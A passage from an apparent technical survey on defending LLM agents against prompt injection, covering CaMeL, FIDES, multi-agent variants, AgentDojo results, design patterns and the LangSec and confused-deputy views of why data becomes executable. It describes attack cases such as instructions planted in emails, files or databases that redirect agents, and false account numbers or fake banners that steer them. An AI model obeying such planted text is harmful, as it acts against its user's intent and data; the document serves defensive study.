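|---|---|
| Added a command to forward the inbox | The plan has no step for it |
| Replaced Bob's address with a stranger's | The policy stops the email and asks the user |
| Replaced the title with that of another file Bob can open | Bob receives the wrong document |
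| Nothing, and Bob can already open the file | Bob receives the right document |
| Nothing, and Bob can't open the file | The policy stops the email and asks the user |

The last row is a problem because people often send a document to give access to someone who doesn't have it. The user then gets the same kind of question about an honest email as about a theft, and has to tell them apart from the address.

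### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these researchers use, simulates an office, a bank, travel bookings and the messaging service Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and about 35 attacker goals. It places instructions for an attacker's goal in an email, file or web page that the agent reads while working on an ordinary task, then checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved the goal.

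According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while its task performance stayed comparable. However, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in later tests an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the model choose each step as it goes, completed 59 and let slightly more attacks through. The adaptation may have caused some of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks.

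*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policies off and on. With the policies off, CaMeL still fixes the plan in advance but doesn't check the values.

| CaMeL's policies | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-5.2 | The same, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5 of 622 | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| On | 0 of 588 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

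The attack counts combine both models and include only finished runs. In this test, the fixed plan provided nearly all the protection, while the policies accounted for most of the lost work.

Developers still need the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a sensible plan for the task, so the fixed plan was bound to stop it. AgentDojo's injections are also mostly commands, but an attacker who knew about CaMeL could instead write a false account number, which the plan would accept.

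Two of the five successful attacks worked because of the plan the privileged model wrote. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The loop interpreted outside text as instructions, which the system was designed to avoid.

### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole plan before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one step, sees the result and chooses the next. FIDES shows trusted results directly to the model and hides untrusted ones in variables. The model can open a variable if it needs to, but from then on FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted.

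Labels combine by simple rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Clara may read one document and Ben, Clara and David another, only Ben and Clara may read a summary of both:

```
{Anna, Ben, Clara} ∩ {Ben, Clara, David} = {Ben, Clara}
```

FIDES uses two main policies. The first permits an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. The second permits the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. For some tools, the agent has to satisfy only one of the two policies.

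The table shows Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. The completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, and the attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES with its policies off | 21 | 60.6% |
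| FIDES | 0 | 50.0% |

FIDES's policies alone stopped every attack but halved the number of completed tasks, because an ordinary agent becomes untrusted as soon as it reads an email. Hiding text in variables recovered 8 percentage points of task completion, and 16 with o1, which reasons better. With its policies off, FIDES let attacks through because the model could still open a variable containing hostile text and then use its tools.

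Choosing one step at a time can also use many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, while the FIDES version added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

### When one agent instructs another

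Many products now use one agent to divide up the work and others to carry it out. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole group. In one example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the result as untrusted, but pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

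Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's result. The other carries values, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They set no policies, so the test measured only how well the plans were protected.

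| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The bottom model scored zero without a defence, so the benchmark can no longer measure what CaMeL would add for the strongest models. The case for using CaMeL with those models depends on attackers who adapt, as the trained attackers did against GPT-5.6 Luna.

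The loss in performance was clearer on a second benchmark, of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Better models write better plans, so the loss should continue to shrink, though not to zero.

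### Steps that depend on what the agent reads

Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests came from planning too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a file can take an extra step, while CaMeL can only follow paths that its plan already contains. Requests such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" are especially difficult, because nobody can list the steps before reading the tasks. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as dependent on the data in this way, and over 40% in banking and Slack.

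A partial solution is to use outside text only to answer a narrow question. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. In FIDES, a quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email can cause an unwanted meeting but can't make the agent do anything else.

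The question can also have several permitted answers, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. As with any approved list, each item must be acceptable even if a stranger picks it.

### False data that contains no command

If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, anyone who can edit the file can redirect the payment by changing the account number, without adding any instructions. Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems, including CaMeL and their own, had encountered either this payment task or a similar attack in which text changes only the agent's answer. Labels can show that the account number came from the file, but not whether it is correct. The agent can either refuse all such payments or check the number against a list of known payees, which must come from outside the file.

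False data can also affect which branch of a plan an agent takes. For example, an attacker can draw a fake cookie banner on a web page for the agent to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tried using additional models to recognise such banners, but the models missed some fakes, and making them stricter disrupted ordinary work.

Even a harmless-looking summary may be false. A hostile email can get the quarantined model to leave out another email's contents or report a meeting that nobody arranged. The agent then does only what its plan allows, but the user makes a decision based on the false summary.

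### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read what, and which actions need protection. Willison worries about leaving these decisions to users, since he finds such settings hard himself after two decades of work on application security. Developers can supply defaults, but a default strict enough to block a stranger's address will also block many legitimate ones, as Bob's case shows.

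Garby and colleagues recovered many of the lost tasks by letting the plan mark specific data as trusted in advance. Their agent completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, about twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both used the payment task, in which the plan had marked a file as trusted and the attacker had replaced its contents.

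Policies also rely on accurate labels, and Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the result count as trusted. Plans routinely insert values into text, so the error matters in practice.

A subtler error involves steps that don't run. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues' own language avoids these implementation failures with tracking rules that they proved correct by computer.

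Some policies cover a whole plan instead of a single call. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects any computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the plan against such rules before any tool runs, which avoids discovering a violation halfway through a long job. If a path through the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model so that it can try again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to make the check possible, so it also rejects some safe plans.

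### Approvals that people will read

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations. Approval requests are most useful when they are rare and show the exact recipient and file, and where each came from.

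Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons of defences should count these interruptions. Many real agents already ask before every action with consequences. GitHub's Copilot Chat in the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, reads without asking but requests approval for other tool calls. Compared with such an agent, labels can save work, because they identify actions that don't need approval. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using the model o3-mini completed without asking anyone:

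| Agent | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a policy fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES, gives the planning model information about the policies so that the model can look for steps that satisfy them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows. If an email lists ten jobs, the user vouches for the email once and the agent does all ten.

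This saves nine clicks but makes the remaining one more important, because a user who vouches for a long email after skimming it also vouches for any instruction near the end. For a payment or a deletion, it is safer to have the user approve the action itself, because the user can see what is about to happen.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Many of these difficulties arise because a general assistant has to accept any request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for limited jobs. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, some of which still let the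 text change the details of an action:

| Pattern | Example | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A customer-service bot picks from a few prepared actions and never reads the results | Which action it picks, if the text is in the customer's message |
| Plan, then execute | An assistant decides to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss | The body of the email |
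| Map-reduce | A separate model decides whether each file is an invoice, and another step collects the invoices | Whether the file containing the text counts as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools finds an address, and another uses it unseen | The address |
| Code, then execute | CaMeL's plan for Bob's document | The values in the plan |
| Context minimisation | A car dealer's bot turns a question into a database search, then deletes the question before it replies | The search |

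The researchers applied these patterns to ten kinds of application. For screening job applications, they suggest map-reduce or the two-model design. With map-reduce, a model handles each applicant separately, so someone who hides instructions in a CV may improve their own rating but can't affect anyone else's. A software engineering agent is harder to restrict because it has to read unfamiliar code and documentation and then decide what to do. The two-model design is the only one of the six patterns they recommend for it.

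### An order of choices for a new agent

A designer can work through the options in this order, stopping when the worst remaining outcome is acceptable:

1. **List the possible requests.** If there are only a few, let the model choose among prepared actions and don't feed the results back to it.
2. **Withhold a power.** Give the agent no private data, no text from strangers or no way to act on the outside world. Remember images, links and shared caches.
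3. **Fix the steps first.** Have the model write its plan from the user's request alone, and keep outside text in variables that the planning model can't read.
4. **Narrow any necessary choice.** If a step has to depend on outside text, accept only yes or no, or an item from a short list on which every item is harmless.
5. **Check the values.** Start with the tools that can send data, spend money or delete things. Compare recipients and account numbers with records that the text's author can't change.
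6. **Ask the user about the rest.** If the questions become frequent, narrow the agent's job instead of adding more of them.

The early steps take less work and leave less room for error. An agent without a sending tool can't send anything, while one that relies on labels needs an interpreter, a set of policies and someone's judgement about which sources to trust. Training the model to resist injections and running the agent's tools on isolated machines both help at any step, but neither replaces these limits.

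Two harmless tests show whether the limits work. In the first, the designer inserts a request for an extra action into a document, such as creating a calendar entry called "test", and asks the agent to summarise the document. The agent shouldn't create the entry. The second tests the checks on values. The designer replaces a colleague's address in the meeting notes with another address the designer owns, then asks the agent to send that colleague a dummy file. If the agent sends the file to the new address without asking first, the notes alone can determine where it sends things.

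## Why data keeps becoming executable

Pickle files, chat templates and emails are very different formats, but each has let an outsider control what someone else's program did. Security researchers disagree about whether these failures share a cause, and their answers lead to different fixes. Someone who blames the format will redesign it, while someone who blames the program's excessive permissions will remove some of them.

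### Inputs as languages

Some formats keep producing new security flaws however often programmers fix the old ones. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, blame the design of such formats. Their approach, language-theoretic security or LangSec, treats the valid inputs to a program as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings that follow certain rules. The code that reads the input is a machine that should accept every string in the language and reject all others. More expressive languages need more powerful machines:

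| Valid inputs | What a machine needs to recognise them |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | A fixed number of internal states |
| Brackets nested to any depth | A stack to keep track of the open brackets |
| A length, followed by that many bytes | Memory in proportion to the input |
| Programs that eventually stop | Unlimited memory, and it may never reach an answer |

For every row except the last, a program can always decide whether an input is valid; for the last, mathematicians have proved that no general method exists. A developer whose format falls in that row can test for years and still not know whether the validity check is right.

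A check also fails if it is weaker than the language it checks. Several research groups tried to stop SQL injection by modelling the permitted queries with a machine from the top row, which can't follow nesting. One group justified this by saying that the kind of nesting that would cause problems didn't occur in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found it in four places in PostgreSQL's grammar.

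Programs that exchange data also have to read it in the same way. Sassaman and colleagues describe web certificates whose names contained a zero byte. The authority that issued them read the whole name, but some browsers stopped at the zero and read the name of a different website. The safetensors audit found a similar mismatch in how duplicate array names were read. A program can check whether two parsers for a simple language accept the same inputs, but there is again no general method for more complicated languages. This is a problem for any scanner that has to predict how a loader will read a file.

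Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a format should give its authors no more computing power than the job requires, and that designers should treat this power as a privilege, like permission to read a file. They point out that web pages have moved in the opposite direction, since HTML4 couldn't express arbitrary computation but HTML5 combined with CSS can.

### The rule of least power

The World Wide Web Consortium had already given similar advice, but mainly to make information easier for other people to reuse. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) recommends the least powerful language that suits the purpose. If a weather service publishes a table, anyone can plot, average or search the data, but if it publishes a program that displays the weather, the usual way to find out what the program contains is to run it.

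Dataset scripts had the same drawback, since nobody could see the rows without running the script.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn give security only a short paragraph in the rule, observing that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure. They also warn that a language too weak for its job leads people to add clumsy workarounds, which can be harder to understand than a more powerful language would have been.

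Neither argument justifies ranking formats by syntax alone, because the risk also depends on everything the program reading the input does with it after parsing. The text `training_tools.Adam` is simple enough for a machine from the top row of the table to recognise, yet a loader that looks up the name may run any class on the computer. A safetensors file needs a more powerful recogniser, because its first eight bytes determine where the header ends, but it can't select any code. Pickle's own machine is also simple, and its danger comes from the functions it can call.

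### Why the pattern returns after a repair

One explanation is that users want to express more than passive data allows. Researchers with a new architecture had to publish code, and dataset publishers wanted a formula instead of thousands of typed offsets. In a 2026 abstract published by LangSec, the field's annual workshop, Hugo O'Connor writes that a language people can extend needs expressive power, which also gives attackers more options. CBCL, his language for communication between agents, lets them define new vocabulary but keeps every extension simple enough to check. He used a computer to prove three safety rules for these extensions.

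Developers sometimes give data more power than users demand. An offset formula needs only a counter and some arithmetic, but fsspec passed it to Jinja2, a complete template language. Jupyter Enterprise Gateway's settings didn't need expressions at all. In both cases, a general-purpose engine was available, and using it took less work than writing a small parser.

Another reason is support for old files, which can leave an unsafe route in a program after it has been repaired. PyTorch's loader still accepted tar archives years after the default format had changed, and loading them bypassed `weights_only=True`. Keras failed to apply safe mode to its older `.h5` format. Developers don't have to preserve this compatibility. Hugging Face removed dataset scripts and accepted that old tutorials would stop working. Compatibility also does little to explain prompt injection, which affected language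 models from the start.

Developers also tend to make software accept input rather than refuse it, since a refused file annoys a user immediately, while an unsafe load usually has no visible consequence. `torch.export.load` could retry a failed restricted load without the restriction, and flair turned the restriction off so that its models would load. Sassaman and colleagues criticise a much older form of this preference, Postel's law, which recommends that internet programs be strict about what they send and tolerant of what they receive. Tolerance helped programs written by different people work together, but it also meant that each accepted a slightly different language. A strict default isn't enough if the input can change it, as LightGlue's configuration could.

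The addition of a second interpreter to a passive format best explains the cases that returned after a repair. FlexTok passed safetensors metadata to Hydra, and llama-cpp-python passed a text field from GGUF files to Jinja2. The plain text in a notebook output was harmless until coding assistants began to read it. None of these formats had to change. A repair covers a format and the programs that read it at the time, but anyone can later write another program that treats one of its text fields as code.

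In *LangSec revisited*, Poll (2018) describes forwarding flaws, in which one program passes input to another without adequate limits. The receiving program may have no bug. Poll attributes much of the problem to strings, the all-purpose data type for text. A string can hold a person's name, a file path, a web page or a database command, and its type doesn't indicate which, or whether anyone has checked it. He recommends more specific types wherever possible, such as whole numbers for the offsets in a dataset's configuration.

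### One cause or two

Bruce Schneier's 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, traces the problem back to the telephone. In the 1960s, callers could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T payphone, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced that tone. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could always imitate them because the network's commands travelled along the same path as their voices. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, sent the commands through a separate channel, so whistling no longer had any effect.

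Schneier puts buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection in the same family. *From Polyglots to Prompt Injections* (Sultanik, 2025), a Trail of Bits talk whose subtitle begins "Parsing Is Still Execution", also connects language models with older parsing problems. Polyglots are files that are valid in two formats at once, like the PDF of the safetensors audit that was also a ZIP archive.

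David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, agrees that SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows all involve a program that handles data as instructions. But in those systems the machine processes data and instructions differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. Parameterised queries do this for databases, and ARM processors can tag regions of memory to enforce what each is for. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a fix to enforce.

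He considers the comparison dangerous because developers who know SQL injection may expect a similarly complete fix, or buy a product that promises one. Many websites adopted SQL before their developers understood injection, and a decade of breaches followed. He fears that companies are repeating this with language models.

The two sides choose different comparisons, but both see limits to separating data from commands in a language model. Schneier thinks developers can't do it the way AT&T did, because people want the model to respond to what it reads. In the position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities compare prompts with database queries and with memory that can't hold executable code, but they conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past any separation that relies on the model itself. Failures that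 fit the same description can therefore need different fixes.

The paper also compares an agent that follows newly found instructions with a web page that loads new scripts. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, and it can confine the script to a sandboxed frame. An agent often can't determine where an instruction came from, and training the model to give that instruction lower priority limits its effect only some of the time.

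ASIDE and the attention gates mark each token's source, although they can't guarantee that the model will treat the token accordingly. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, 2025) is therefore too pessimistic when it states that no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of tokens.

The comparison with SQL has also been useful, since CaMeL's fixed plan works much like a parameterised query. The boundary between instructions and data is in the program around the model, where David C wants developers to put their safeguards. His objection to the comparison is strongest against people who expect the same boundary inside the model.

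### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The alternative diagnosis comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system also let the compiler write to its own directory, where it recorded statistics and where the company kept its billing file. When a user chose the billing file for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

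The user supplied only a name, and the compiler did what its programmers had written. But it had rights from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in that directory, and it had no way to specify which to use when opening a file. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra licence.

Checking the name wouldn't have been a good fix, because some users had legitimate reasons to write in that directory and the list of sensitive files could change at any time. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two.

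Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that identify a file and give permission to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler has a separate one for its statistics. A user without access to the billing file can't pass the compiler a capability for it, so the compiler doesn't need to check any names.

Recent papers apply Hardy's term "confused deputy" to agents in two ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it when a known user gets an agent to do something that the user isn't allowed to do. For example, an employee might get everyone's salary by asking an agent whose account can read the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it when injected text gets an agent to use its legitimate authority in a way that wasn't intended.

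Giving the agent only the employee's own rights prevents the salary leak, but it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from answering Daniel's email, because the assistant's user was allowed to send emails. David C suggests a stricter rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. Daniel can't send email from the user's account, so the assistant couldn't either after reading his message. The rule is simple, but it leaves an assistant that has read a stranger's email able to do very little for its user.

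Capabilities alone don't solve the problem for language models. Hardy's compiler reliably uses the right capability because a programmer has specified which one goes with each file. A model that holds several may choose the wrong one after reading hostile text. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers can only reduce the risk. CaMeL avoids some of that risk by having an ordinary program check each tool call.

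### Cases that fit badly

Expressive formats don't easily explain memory corruption. GGUF's container has no way to name a function, yet *Lethal Language Models*, a 2025 conference talk, describes several memory corruption bugs in how Ollama, a program for running models locally, handled GGUF files. LangSec researchers include such bugs in their account. In *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) use "weird machine" to mean the accidental computer that a program's bugs or features make available to hostile inputs. On this view, an attacker programs the weird machine just as someone writing a pickle file programs the pickle machine.

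That view helps explain attacks, but it obscures a difference that matters for preventing them. Poll distinguishes bugs in processing an input from careless forwarding of it. An attack on a PDF viewer's parser depends on a bug in that viewer, while a malicious macro uses an intentional feature of Microsoft Office. Fixing the bug stops the first attack, but the macro still works until somebody restricts the feature.

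A simpler format gives programmers fewer opportunities to make memory errors, and a memory-safe language prevents most of these errors without changing the format. In a keynote on C and C++ programs, Wallach (2026) lists twelve other remedies that people have tried, including training, testing, sandboxing and special hardware. Hardy's diagnosis adds little here beyond the point that an attacker gains less by taking over a parser with few rights.

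In the July 2026 intrusion, the HDF5 file made a worker open a path chosen by an outsider, which fits Hardy's account almost exactly. Poll's account can also cover the case if file paths are treated as a language and the misuse of a path as a forwarding flaw. But the danger came more from the worker's access rights than from the path's complexity, since the same path would have been harmless on a machine with no private files.

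Hardy's remedy would be to give the worker access to the uploaded files but no right to open others by name. Removing external references from the format would also work, but some scientists use them. Poll's discussion of responsibility supports the HDF Group's side against its critics, because he argues that a developer who connects an application to a powerful general-purpose service must make sure that nobody can misuse the service through outside input.

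False information is the worst fit for both explanations. A bill with a false account number contains no command, and the user did ask the agent to pay it. In a keynote on parsing, Wallach quotes Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a text can be grammatical and still be nonsense. Similarly, a parser can't tell a real account number from a false one. Schneier on Security calls this a lack of integrity, since "Text can claim anything", and a signature on a document doesn't make its contents true.

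Authority is still part of the problem with the bill, because whoever wrote it shouldn't be able to decide who receives the user's money. A list of known payees prevents this. But an assistant that repeats a false claim from an email hasn't misused any permission, and correcting the error requires another source.

### Advice that differs

LangSec's distinctive advice is to check the whole input before acting on any part of it. A pickle loader can't ordinarily do this, because it calls functions while it is still reading the file. LangSec researchers also recommend generating parsers from a written grammar, so that different programs are more likely to interpret the same input the same way, and rejecting anything the grammar doesn't allow. These measures don't depend on what permissions the program reading the file has. They protect a researcher who loads a model on a laptop full of private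 files, whereas someone following Hardy's approach would first have to move the loading somewhere safer.

An email assistant can't use the same approach on its inputs, because it has to accept whatever people write, but it can use it on the model's output. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono criticise agents that run any SQL a model writes, and recommend accepting only queries in a restricted language defined by the developer. If that language has no command for deleting records, a hijacked model can't delete any through the database tool. It can still request the wrong records if the language permits the query.

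People who see the problem as a confused deputy assume the opposite, that the system reading the data will sometimes be fooled. David C advises developers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to abandon the application if the remaining risk is too great. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may expose them. This advice applies even to bugs that nobody has found yet. But it gives a publisher no reason to prefer safetensors to pickle, and every user has to set up the limits separately.

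*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats defending against injection and controlling authority as one problem. It argues that filtering hostile text deals only with a symptom if authority is not also limited, and that limiting authority deals with only part of the cause unless the system also tracks the influence of outside text. In the CaMeL example, the policy checked the recipient, but a change to the notes could still send Bob the wrong document.

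A designer's approach depends on whether the input could do its job in a simpler form. It makes sense to simplify weights, tables and offsets first, since this spares every later user the work of containing them. Emails and web pages can't be simplified this way, so the designer has to start by deciding what the agent is allowed to do after reading them.
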